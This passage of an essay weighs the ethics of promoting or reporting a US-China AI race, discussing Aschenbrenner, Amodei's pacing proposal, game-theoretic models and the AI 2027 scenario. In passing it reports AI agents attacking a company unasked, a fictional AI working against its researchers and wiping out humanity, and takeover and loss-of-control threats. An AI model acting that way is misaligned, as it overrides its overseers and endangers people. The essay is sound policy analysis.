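Declaring a race makes it only partly real. A government can announce a goal without building any data centres, or while pursuing a different goal. The United States also can't put China in a race by declaring one, although it can give China a reason to enter. The White House named the world's largest AI ecosystem as the prize, so its declaration could make it true that America was racing for markets and standards while Reed's headline about AGI remained false.

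### The case for a lead

Nothing so far shows that promoting a race is wrong. If the United States ought to win, saying so serves the public, and those who know it have a duty to speak up.

Aschenbrenner's best argument is that only a healthy lead gives a country time to be careful. If engineers need six months at a critical moment to make sure they can control a new system, a country two years ahead can pause and still lead by 18 months, but a country two months ahead would fall four months behind. In a close race, both sides therefore have a strong reason to skip the pause.

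His other main argument is that an authoritarian victory might be permanent. Dictators have always depended on soldiers and police, who can refuse orders, join a revolt or plot a coup. A dictator with an obedient army of robots wouldn't face that risk, and AI systems could examine every citizen for signs of dissent. Aschenbrenner says he prefers democracy because free societies are better at finding and correcting their mistakes. His argument doesn't depend on Americans having better values, and he says he doesn't know what the right values are. Even someone who thinks badly of American foreign policy could accept this argument, because voters can remove an American government.

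A lead might also make cooperation easier. Anthropic, the company Dario Amodei runs, has described two scenarios for 2028. In one, the United States has kept its advantage in computing power, and Anthropic thinks the United States and China would be most likely to work together on safety in this scenario. In the other, Chinese companies have caught up or pulled ahead, and authoritarian governments shape the rules for AI.

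Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum oppose racing but mention two more arguments for it. If AGI could cure diseases, more people will die with every year of delay. And if researchers need powerful models to learn how to control powerful models, slowing AI down will slow safety research too. Unlike the arguments about a lead, these would be reasons for speed even without competition from China.

The last argument was better a few years ago. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have learned much from the models of that time. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By September 2026, he thought researchers had plenty to study, so an extra year or two would be very useful.

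### What it could cost to win

Katzke and Futerman accept the main premises of the case for racing. They assume that superintelligence gives its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and want above all to survive. They argue from these premises that a race would be disastrous even for the country in the lead.

They begin with war. A nuclear power that saw the United States approaching the ability to disarm it would have reason to strike first, perhaps with a cyberattack or a limited attack on data centres and chip factories. The leader could avoid this danger in only three ways:

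- The rival doesn't understand what superintelligence would mean. This contradicts the premise that governments are well informed.
- The leader keeps its project secret. Katzke and Futerman think this is probably impossible for something so large.
- The rival thinks it can still win. But then the race is close, and the leader may lose it.

Aschenbrenner expects a rival that knows it has lost to accept a deal, while Katzke and Futerman think such a rival has the most reason to attack, which directly challenges the idea of a healthy lead. His deal is supposed to remove that motive, but it depends on an American promise that would be hard to enforce once the United States had complete dominance. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider preventive war especially plausible when a country can't make that kind of promise credible. Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI might help countries make binding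 commitments, but that help would come too late to prevent a war over whether anyone should build it.

The next danger Katzke and Futerman describe is loss of control. A system that could defeat China's armed forces could also defeat those of the United States if it escaped from the people who built it. They don't estimate how likely this is, but they point out that superintelligence would give a decisive advantage only if its abilities grew extremely fast, since otherwise rivals would keep up. They add that control should be hardest to keep during such fast growth.

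Supporters of a lead can reply that it would give the country time to halt for safety, but that helps only if the country does halt when it needs to. It won't know precisely how far behind its rival is. Its politicians may also have told voters for years that America must win, which would make a voluntary six-month halt very hard to defend. Someone who promotes a lead for the sake of safety therefore has reason to say in advance when the country should use it to halt.

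Katzke and Futerman also think that winning could end American democracy. Whoever controlled a system able to overpower a rival state would have unprecedented power at home, and a hurried, secret project would give the public no say in it. This weakens Aschenbrenner's argument about permanent tyranny, because an American president could use obedient robots too. But the argument still has some force, because a country that starts with elections, courts and a free press has a better chance of keeping such power in check than one that doesn't.

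Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five ways in which advanced AI could kill at least 100 million people or do comparable harm, from a takeover by AI systems to a gradual breakdown of society. The five rest on different assumptions, so rejecting one gives little reason to reject the others. Suppose, for illustration, that each has a 2% chance of happening, independently of the rest, and that a race doubles this to 4%. The chance of at least one catastrophe then rises from about 10% to about 18%. A supporter of racing therefore can't answer the objection by arguing that one of the dangers is far-fetched.

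### When the costs change the decision

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum model the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma. A country's payoff is 4 if it races alone, 3 if both countries hold back, 2 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone, so it does better by racing whatever its rival does.

Now suppose racing lowers a country's expected payoff by 1.5 because of the risk of war and loss of control. Racing alone is then worth 2.5 and racing together 0.5. Each country now prefers mutual restraint, but it still prefers racing to being left behind. Katzke and Futerman call this situation a "trust dilemma", which is another name for the stag hunt. With these numbers, racing is the better choice only if the rival is more than 50% likely to race.

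A supporter of racing can reply that the United States would still suffer if it held back and China lost control of a superintelligent system. Suppose the United States also bears the full loss of 1.5 when China races alone. Racing then becomes the better choice whenever the chance that China races is above 1/5. This shared danger is therefore a strong reason to seek an agreement, but it is also a reason to race for anyone who believes no agreement will hold.

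Much therefore depends on whether inspectors could catch a cheat in time. Katzke and Futerman think they could, because a superintelligence project would look quite different from civilian AI and would not be part of the ordinary economy. In their view, inspections have worked best under these conditions. Their argument looks more doubtful now than in 2024. According to Amodei, AI is increasingly able to build the next generation of AI, and the companies where this is happening also sell their models to businesses. Inspectors might struggle to tell which computers were serving customers and which were working on superintelligence.

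Aschenbrenner's worry about cheating is serious, but the possibility of cheating doesn't by itself show that a treaty would fail. A treaty could survive if a secret project took two years and inspectors would notice it within two months, but not if the project took two months and inspectors needed two years to notice it. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth, and spending on inspection methods could change the answer.

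Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that American policy affects whether China races. If the United States races, China becomes more likely to do so, while offers of cooperation or carefully designed threats might make it less likely. A writer who says that America must race because China will has to consider how his own advice affects what China does.

Neither side has won this argument. The objections are strong enough that "America must win" is not obviously good advice, especially if it means going as fast as possible. But an informed, decent person could still conclude that the United States should stay ahead, and it can't be wrong in itself to say so in public.

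### Answerable, and perhaps to blame

Albert Einstein once promoted something like an arms race. In August 1939 he signed a letter to President Roosevelt, written largely by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs possible. The letter noted that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over, and urged the government to support American research. Germany never came close to building a bomb, and Einstein later said that he would have done nothing if he had known this.

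He was answerable for the letter, meaning that others could rightly ask him to justify it, and he seems to have accepted that. It is much harder to say he was to blame, because German chemists had discovered nuclear fission only months before, he told Roosevelt what the worry was based on, and a Nazi monopoly on the bomb would have been a catastrophe.

People who say that America must win are asking for a policy, so they can't avoid discussing its results by saying that they only described the world. Whether they deserve blame depends on how good their case was and how responsibly they made it. A responsible advocate has evidence that the rival is racing or soon will be, weighs the policy's downsides, treats the alternatives fairly, and is open about what they stand to gain.

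By these standards Aschenbrenner does quite well on the dangers of racing, since he describes the risks of war and of losing control in frightening detail. He was also open about having money at stake. In a note on a Stanford Digital Economy Lab page (2024), he introduces himself as the founder of an investment firm focused on AGI. He does worse on alternatives. His whole case for racing depends on there being no safety treaty, yet he dismisses the idea of one in a paragraph and a footnote, with a joke about climate agreements. His other serious fault is that he slides from what China could do to speaking of "this race". He deserves criticism for these two faults more than for wanting the United States to win.

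Wang's advertisement meets almost none of the standards, because a slogan is too short to present evidence or discuss drawbacks. The commission had a staff, a budget and official standing, so we can expect more from it than from one essayist.

Advocates also remain responsible for their position after they publish. The physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project because he feared a German bomb, and he left in late 1944 after learning that Germany had given up trying to build one. A writer who supports a race because China is racing should be just as ready to say so if China turns out not to be racing.

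### Amodei's two requests

Dario Amodei's essay of September 2026 is hard to classify because he asks American companies to slow down but also wants the United States to stay ahead. He gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second is that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being asked to. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

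Amodei proposes three steps, which don't have to happen strictly in order. AI companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, permanently, and Anthropic committed to doing this regardless of what others did. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as that is possible and verifiable.

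He then asks for measures against China. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists restrictions on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against the theft of models, and action against unauthorised "distillation", in which a company trains its model on answers from someone else's model.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that a country in a race has two priorities: to avoid slowing itself down and to slow its competitors down. Amodei rejects the first and keeps the second. He is promoting an American lead without promoting a faster American programme, so calling him simply a supporter or an opponent of the race leaves out half of what he asks for.

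The two requests may be more compatible than they look. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese laboratories are six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American work. It compares them to cyclists who save energy by riding close behind the leader. If American companies held each new model back for an extra six months, Chinese laboratories would have to wait about six months longer to learn from it, so the gap might hardly change. Limits on American computing power or automated research would shrink the lead more, but probably wouldn't eliminate it. If this is right, Speaker Johnson was wrong to assume that a pause would simply let China overtake the United States.

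The Chinese state newspaper China Daily called Anthropic's proposal "a coordinated play" meant to blunt China's progress, win friendly policies in Washington and keep investors interested, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. China Daily also compared the plan to a club that writes its membership rules before announcing the guest list.

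This reading has some support. Amodei says that pacing could work without giving up the American lead, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. But a bid for advantage over China doesn't explain why he would let outsiders inspect his own company, or why he wants to limit how fast American laboratories improve their models. China Daily also supported cooperation between the two countries on dangers that neither can manage alone, so it did not reject the underlying worry.

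Some Western critics think that Amodei's second request undermines his first. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks that Amodei asserts the grave danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks how a small advantage in models would lead to military domination, and why the United States should expect to control an AI powerful enough to achieve it. Falcucci, in a letter to The Straits Times titled *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, grants that the case for export controls may be sound. But he objects to opening an appeal for partnership with the threat from China, because he doubts that Beijing will negotiate after Amodei has called it a "grave danger".

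Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept an agreement that keeps it permanently in second place. He thinks the United States should therefore be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual deal. Anthropic, by contrast, expects the best chance of cooperation when America is well ahead. If Salib is right, export controls could still be useful in bargaining, but not as a way to keep China behind permanently.

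Amodei is responsible for both requests, and asking for a slowdown doesn't excuse him from defending the export controls. He intends the controls to hold Chinese companies back. He presumably doesn't intend them to make Beijing distrust his safety warnings, but he could have foreseen that they would, and Chinese newspapers were saying so within days.

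## When a writer who only describes shares responsibility

Pryor and Amodei each asked for something, so critics can ask them to defend it. Reed asked for nothing. If she shares responsibility for a race, it must be because of what her article did and what she could have expected it to do. The authorship charge against her has four premises:

1. Her article foreseeably made a race more likely.
2. She could have reported the same facts with less of that effect.
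3. She had no sufficient reason not to.
4. Anyone who does this bears some responsibility for the race.

If all four are true, Reed bears some responsibility, so anyone who wants to clear her has to reject at least one of them.

### Could she have foreseen it?

Nobody knows whether articles like Reed's make a race more likely, and a report could frighten governments into talks or into racing. If researchers can't tell which way the effect goes, it seems unfair to require a reporter to.

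But foreseeing a harm doesn't require certainty. A man who burns leaves beside his neighbour's barn on a windy day probably won't set the barn on fire, but he can foresee that he might. Reed knows that frightened governments sometimes arm themselves, and that critics have complained for years about articles like hers.

This reply helps the critics less than they might hope, because Reed's article might help prevent a race, whereas burning leaves can't prevent a barn fire. Suppose the article has a 3 in 10,000 chance of tipping a government into racing and a 2 in 10,000 chance of persuading one to negotiate. On balance, it then makes a race slightly more likely. If these invented numbers were swapped, it would make a race slightly less likely, and no reporter could tell the two cases apart.

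However, she can often tell which parts of her article encourage racing and which encourage negotiation. An unsupported headline that Beijing is racing gives a senator a reason to support a race and hardly any reason to support negotiation. A paragraph about the two governments' agreement to warn each other of AI accidents does the opposite. Critics therefore have a better case against particular sentences than against her decision to publish.

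### Could she have written it differently?

If the news itself is frightening, rewording it won't help much. A reporter who had discovered a real Chinese programme to reach superintelligence first couldn't describe it without worrying someone. The charge of sharing responsibility would fail against her, much as it does against Robert Peston over Northern Rock.

Reed doesn't have that news, as far as the public evidence shows. She can show that American companies are racing and that some Chinese companies want AGI, but her headline goes further. If she replaced it with a headline about the companies, she would lose no facts, because the claim about Beijing was never established. She could also add the evidence against that claim. That would go beyond reporting the same facts, but critics can fairly ask for it if readers needed the additional ones.

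### Would this silence honest reporters?

The most serious objection is that editors would drop important stories if they had to answer for whatever governments did in response, since they could always avoid blame by not publishing. Officials would also abuse such a standard. A minister embarrassed by a report on a secret AI weapon could accuse the newspaper of fuelling an arms race.

However, a critic who makes the charge is asking Reed to give a reason, not to stay silent, and many reasons are good enough. She could answer that readers needed that detail to judge the programme, or that the calmer headline would have been false. It is not enough that the frightening headline got more clicks. If she answers "It never occurred to me", she explains what she did but doesn't justify it.

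Public blame can still silence people, even if nobody proposes a law. The best protection is to judge silence and reassurance by the same standard as alarm, so that keeping quiet is no longer the safe choice. Suppose a newspaper had good evidence of a Chinese crash programme but suppressed the story, and Congress, unaware of the danger, turned down an offer of talks. The editor would have to answer for that silence, just as a writer would for a false alarm.

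People will still notice the articles newspapers publish more than the ones they don't, so reporters will feel more pressure to leave things out than to put them in. Critics should therefore give reporters the benefit of the doubt in close cases.

### Foreseen harm and complicity

Reed might grant everything so far and say that she isn't responsible for a harm she didn't intend. The doctrine of double effect, which philosophers usually trace to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of killing in self-defence, gives this reply some support. In its usual form, a person may do something with a bad effect if she meets four conditions:

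- What she does isn't wrong in itself.
- She intends only the good effect.
- The bad effect isn't her means of achieving the good one.
- The good effect is important enough to justify the bad one.

A pilot may sometimes bomb a weapons factory knowing that people nearby will die, but may not bomb those people to break the enemy's morale.

Reed meets the conditions about her intentions, since she would be happy if Beijing ignored her article. Whether the good effect is important enough depends on what readers learned from it. The political theorist Michael Walzer found these conditions too lenient. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), he argued that soldiers must also try to reduce the harm they foresee, even at some risk to themselves. If that applies to writers, the doctrine doesn't excuse someone who could easily have written a less harmful article. Reed's case then depends again on the premises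 about what alternatives she had and why she rejected them.

Some well-meaning writers also fail the condition about means. Suppose a campaigner believes that Congress will fund research on controlling AI only if it fears China, so he exaggerates the Chinese programme. He can't call the fear a side effect, because his plan depends on it.

Policymakers are responsible for what they freely choose, but others can share that responsibility, just as a person who knowingly sells petrol to an arsonist shares the blame for the fire. A single text probably changes little, so its writer should bear only a small share. But if that share were zero, no writer would be responsible for what a thousand such texts did together.

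Chiara Lepora, a doctor who worked for Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin offer a way to judge how much responsibility a writer shares. In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), they argue that how complicit a person is depends on how bad the main wrong is, how much she contributes to it, whether she acts freely, and whether she knows or should know what she is contributing to. Sharing the wrongdoer's purpose makes her complicity worse, but she can be complicit without sharing it.

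Lepora and Goodin discuss the refugee camps that grew up outside Rwanda after the 1994 genocide. People who had organised the killing controlled many of the camps and took some of the food, so aid workers who fed the refugees also strengthened the killers. Lepora and Goodin hold that the aid workers could be complicit and still be right to stay. Calling a writer complicit in an AI race therefore doesn't settle whether she should have published.

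By these measures Reed's share of the responsibility is small, because her contribution is remote and she doesn't want a race. A speechwriter who drafts a president's announcement of a race contributes far more.

Complicity also requires a wrongdoer. If officials in both capitals race because each side reasonably fears the other, perhaps none of them does anything wrong, and in that case Reed is not complicit. She would be more like someone who gives two drivers careless directions in fog and may be at fault for those directions if the drivers crash, even if both drove sensibly.

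### Answerability, blame and the writer's job

The philosopher David Shoemaker distinguishes being answerable for an action from being accountable for it. Reed is answerable for her headline if it makes sense to ask why she chose it over the alternatives, since the choice reflects her judgement of the reasons she had. She is accountable for it if others can fittingly resent her for showing too little regard for the people it affected.

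A reporter who makes a reasonable mistake after checking her evidence and considering how Beijing might react is answerable for it but not blameworthy. She is also blameworthy if she suspected that the headline was false and kept it because it would sell. Many arguments about talk of an AI race could end once someone asked the writer for her reasons and she gave good ones.

What counts as a good reason depends partly on the writer's job:

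- A reporter has a duty to inform the public. The American Society of Professional Journalists also tells its members to balance the public's need for information against potential harm.
- A forecaster has to say what she thinks is likely, even if she wishes nobody expected it. In return she owes readers her probabilities and a way to check them later.
- An adviser is supposed to influence a decision, so she can't call that influence an accident. She owes her client the alternatives, including not racing.
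- An official who says that his country is in a race may be helping to decide that it is, so he has to defend the policy as well as the description.

Many people have more than one of these jobs. They can help readers by saying which one they are doing.

### One article, two hopes

Imagine two more journalists, Adler and Moss, who write an article together about the United States and China. Adler thinks America is complacent and hopes the article will start a race. Moss thinks a race would be a catastrophe and hopes the article will prevent one. They agree on every word and both sign it.

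There is only one article, so the evidence, the tone and the effects in Beijing are the same for both of them. An editor deciding whether to print it needs to know whether it is accurate and what effects it is likely to have. She might check Adler's facts more carefully if she knew what he wanted, but if the article passes, his hopes don't make it wrong to print. Some philosophers, including T. M. Scanlon, hold more generally that intentions seldom determine whether an act is permissible, although they matter to how we judge the person.

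A defender of double effect could reply that the two journalists did different things, because only Adler tried to start a race. This reply has some merit. If the article is forgotten within a week, Adler's attempt has failed. Moss's hope may have come true, though not because of anything she wrote.

Their hopes also affect what they do next. If a senator quotes the article in support of a crash programme, Moss writes to tell him he has misunderstood it, while Adler sends him more material. So readers who learn what each wanted have good reason to trust Adler's next article less. If the original article does help cause a race, Adler also deserves more blame, because he was trying to cause one.

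The writer's motive therefore mostly affects how we judge the person. It doesn't make an accurate article wrong to publish or excuse a careless one, even when the writer describes a race in order to prevent one.

### AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) tells a month-by-month story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. The Chinese government enters the race only in mid-2026, when its leader, who had distrusted software companies, gives in to hawks and begins to merge the country's AI research. In August 2027, American officials believe they must keep going or lose catastrophically to China, and Chinese overtures about an arms control treaty fail.

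In September 2027 researchers find signs that OpenBrain's best system is working against them, while DeepCent is only two months behind. In October a whistleblower leaks their memo to the press, and a new committee of company and government representatives has to decide whether to stop using the system. In the "race" ending the Americans carry on and AI wipes out humanity, while in the "slowdown" ending people stay in control. The officials' fear of China is one of the main reasons for the fatal choice. Unlike *Situational Awareness*, the scenario never tells America to win.

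*AI 2027* says that it is "not a recommendation or exhortation" and that its goal is accuracy. A footnote denies any attempt at a self-fulfilling prophecy and adds, "we hope that what we depict does not come to pass!" But the paper is also meant to start a conversation about how to steer towards better futures, and it says plainly that slowing down is the better choice at the fork. By the tests for endorsing and recommending, it is more than a forecast, though it promotes caution and not a race.

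They also saw the danger that such a scenario could fulfil itself. When the journalist Jasmine Sun asked Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, about this in *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)* (2025), he said he worried that AI companies would use the scenario to raise money and to excuse cutting corners on safety by saying "But China!" He said the thought kept him up at night "a bit".

Kokotajlo answered that the companies would find some other excuse for what they already wanted to do, and that the benefits of making the public think about the danger were well worth the risk. The first answer isn't enough by itself, for the same reason that a getaway driver can't defend himself by saying the gang would have found another driver. The two answers also seem to conflict, since he expects little influence when it would do harm and a lot when it would do good. They are consistent only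 if the companies have made up their minds and the public hasn't, which is quite plausible.

He also compared keeping quiet to sitting on a bus heading for a cliff and telling nobody, in case the driver accelerates. The comparison is persuasive, but it leaves out a rival bus. A driver who is afraid of losing to that bus may speed up when he hears about both it and the cliff, unless he believes the cliff is there and fears it more. A warning works only on people who believe it, as in the game with danger included.

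At least one important reader took in both parts. In May 2025, Vice President JD Vance told Ross Douthat of The New York Times that he had read the scenario. (Kokotajlo told Sun that Vance wins the presidency in 2028 in it.) When Douthat asked whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause.

Someone who wanted a pause could call this a failure, because the vice president had read a story about the dangers of racing and answered with a reason to race. He didn't dismiss a pause, though, and many politicians would have. American officials had been talking about beating China for years, so nobody can tell how much of his answer came from the scenario. People also discussed the scenario on Chinese news sites, forums and video platforms, and its effect on officials there is even harder to judge.

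Do the four premises hold for *AI 2027*? Its writers foresaw that some people might use it to justify racing, but they did not expect it to do more harm than good. They had reason to think a frightening account of the dangers would help, and in the 2018 survey experiment, the article on dangers did slightly reduce support for military AI.

The best complaint against "AI 2027" is that it could have told its story in a less dangerous way. China doesn't choose to slow down at the fork in either ending, so a hurried reader could conclude that the important thing is for Americans to stay in charge. Scott Alexander, a co-author, also rewrote the text several times to make it more engaging, and readers may remember the espionage and the arms race better than the warning. A third ending in which the American and Chinese governments agreed early might have corrected this.

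The authors had a good reason not to wait for such an ending. They thought superintelligence might arrive within a few years and that society was nowhere near ready. They would also have failed as forecasters if they had left out the race because it was unwelcome. They were answerable for what they wrote, but Kokotajlo gave a serious answer, and the case for blaming them is weak.

The same group published the missing ending 15 months later, in July 2026. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes it as "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay its arrival until 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the group thought people could slow superintelligence down but not stop it. According to Semafor, the plan included a temporary pause in the most advanced AI research, and Kokotajlo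 said he and his colleagues were "not exactly de-growthers". Alexander, in *Introducing Plan A*, called the plan a wish list.

Publishing the plan separately from the forecast, *AI 2027*, made it easy to tell them apart, so readers can criticise the predictions or the recommendations independently. It also meant that the frightening story circulated for more than a year without a detailed plan for avoiding what it described, although the authors had linked to a short article with some of their proposals.

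Even the plan depends on a version of the race claim. One reader commented under the AI Futures Project announcement that the plan assumes political leaders will see AI and the rivalry with China as one problem by 2028, whereas most politicians see them as separate. To persuade leaders to sign an agreement against racing, the authors first have to convince them that a race exists or is coming. Kokotajlo discussed how such an agreement might come about, and what would probably happen without one, in an interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026).

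### An official on the telephone

On 18 January 2025, Jim VandeHei and Mike Allen of Axios published a column titled "Behind the Curtain: A chilling, 'catastrophic' warning". Jake Sullivan had called them in his last days as President Biden's national security adviser. He said the next few years would decide whether AI led to catastrophe, and whether America or China came out ahead. The reporters summarized his message in their own words, writing that America had to perfect the technology quickly and beat China, but would probably have to cooperate with China too.

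This was news, because voters should hear what the official who coordinates American security policy thinks is at stake. Biden's officials were telling reporters much the same in private. Rendall and colleagues cite the column to show that a story about a race had taken hold in the United States, and it can support that claim. It is good evidence of what American officials believed, but much weaker evidence of what Chinese officials wanted.

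A reader in Beijing could reasonably have become more worried. But the charge mostly fails here, because she would be worried that a man in Sullivan's position held these views, and the reporters couldn't have reported the news without that effect.

It has more force against the summary. When reporters condense an official's advice into their own sentences, readers can easily forget whose advice it is, and "Sullivan says America must beat China" becomes "America must beat China". Repeating his name would have added a few words. Sullivan phoned reporters because he wanted the incoming administration to take AI seriously, and readers can weigh his warning better if they know that.

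Private remarks make attribution harder. An official may be more honest about his motives when speaking anonymously than on television, so if the private aim differs from the public one, a reporter has a strong reason to publish it. But readers can't check who the official is or what he stands to gain. The reporter should at least ask him how he knows what China wants, and print his answer or report that he declined to give one.

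Sullivan is responsible for more than the reporters are, because his job as an adviser was to influence policy and he chose what to say and when to say it. His warning also mentioned cooperation with China, and anyone who quotes only the part about winning is responsible for omitting the cooperation.

### Denying an arms race in the headline

A critic who wants to deny that there is an arms race has to mention one. In May 2023 Time published an article by Katja Grace, an AI researcher, called "AI Is Not an Arms Race". She compared AI development to a group of people standing on thin ice with treasure on the far shore. If one of them sprints for it, everyone may fall in. But a careless reader who sees only the headline may remember only that it linked AI with an arms race.

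The linguist George Lakoff, who is well known for this worry, points out that people told not to think of an elephant think of one. Research on corrections is more reassuring. Ullrich Ecker and colleagues reported in 2017 that corrections worked better when they repeated the false claim than when they avoided it, perhaps because readers could then see exactly what was wrong. Grace's headline includes the correction. A headline like "Inside the Myth of the AI Arms Race" is a little riskier, since a reader who overlooks the word "Myth" gets the opposite message.

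The danger is greater when the denial appears far from the claim. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't believe that a race to AGI has begun, but at the start of their paper they say so only in a footnote. Someone who skims the opening, which lists many people who want to race, could conclude that the race is well under way.

Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, goes further and reprints some of the most frightening lines in *AI 2027*, including the fictional officials' fear of losing to China. He does it to ridicule them. Lindsay, who teaches international affairs at Georgia Tech, thinks defence contractors and the officials who buy weapons gain from "brandishing the prospect of Chinese or Russian victory". A reader can't judge that complaint without seeing the kind of language he means, so he has enough reason to quote it.

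Lindsay's own forecasts are more open to criticism. He puts the chance of AGI by 2027, or even by 2041, at approximately zero. Others who study the subject disagree strongly, and if he is wrong, readers who believed him will be less prepared. The same standard applies to false comfort and false alarm, so he is as responsible for his estimate as Kokotajlo is for his.

### What a describer can do

Reed can make clear who is racing by writing that American companies are racing each other and that Beijing's aims are unclear. She would lose a simple headline and probably some readers, who may go to a rival paper with a blunter story. If senators then quote that story instead of hers, her care will have achieved less than she hoped.

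Writers can attribute the claim that a race is under way instead of asserting it. Rendall and colleagues write that this "narrative has taken hold" in the United States, which is true whether or not there is a race. Amadori and colleagues go further by naming sources. In their chapter on the belief that the first country to build superintelligence will overpower the rest, 18 of the first 28 footnotes cite Leopold Aschenbrenner, Dario Amodei, or the strategy paper by Hendrycks, Wang and Schmidt. The footnotes show readers how few people supply much of the argument.

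A newspaper has no room for 28 footnotes, and heavy attribution tires readers. It can also make a well-supported fact look doubtful or let a writer hide behind one-sided quotations.

Reed can include the facts that count against her headline, such as the absence of AGI from China's main plan for AI. This takes space and makes her story less dramatic. But if somebody found strong proof of a secret Chinese programme, quoting a doubter just to look fair would leave readers less well informed.

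Reed could state the feedback risk by writing, "Officials in both countries may read reports like this one, and some analysts think that such reports make a race more likely." The evidence is thin, so she would have to keep the "may" and the "some". She might sound self-important, and an official who disliked her article could quote the sentence against her. Kokotajlo described a similar worry on a podcast. If he had put it at the top of *AI 2027*, readers would have known what to watch for, but he might also have given the companies the idea.
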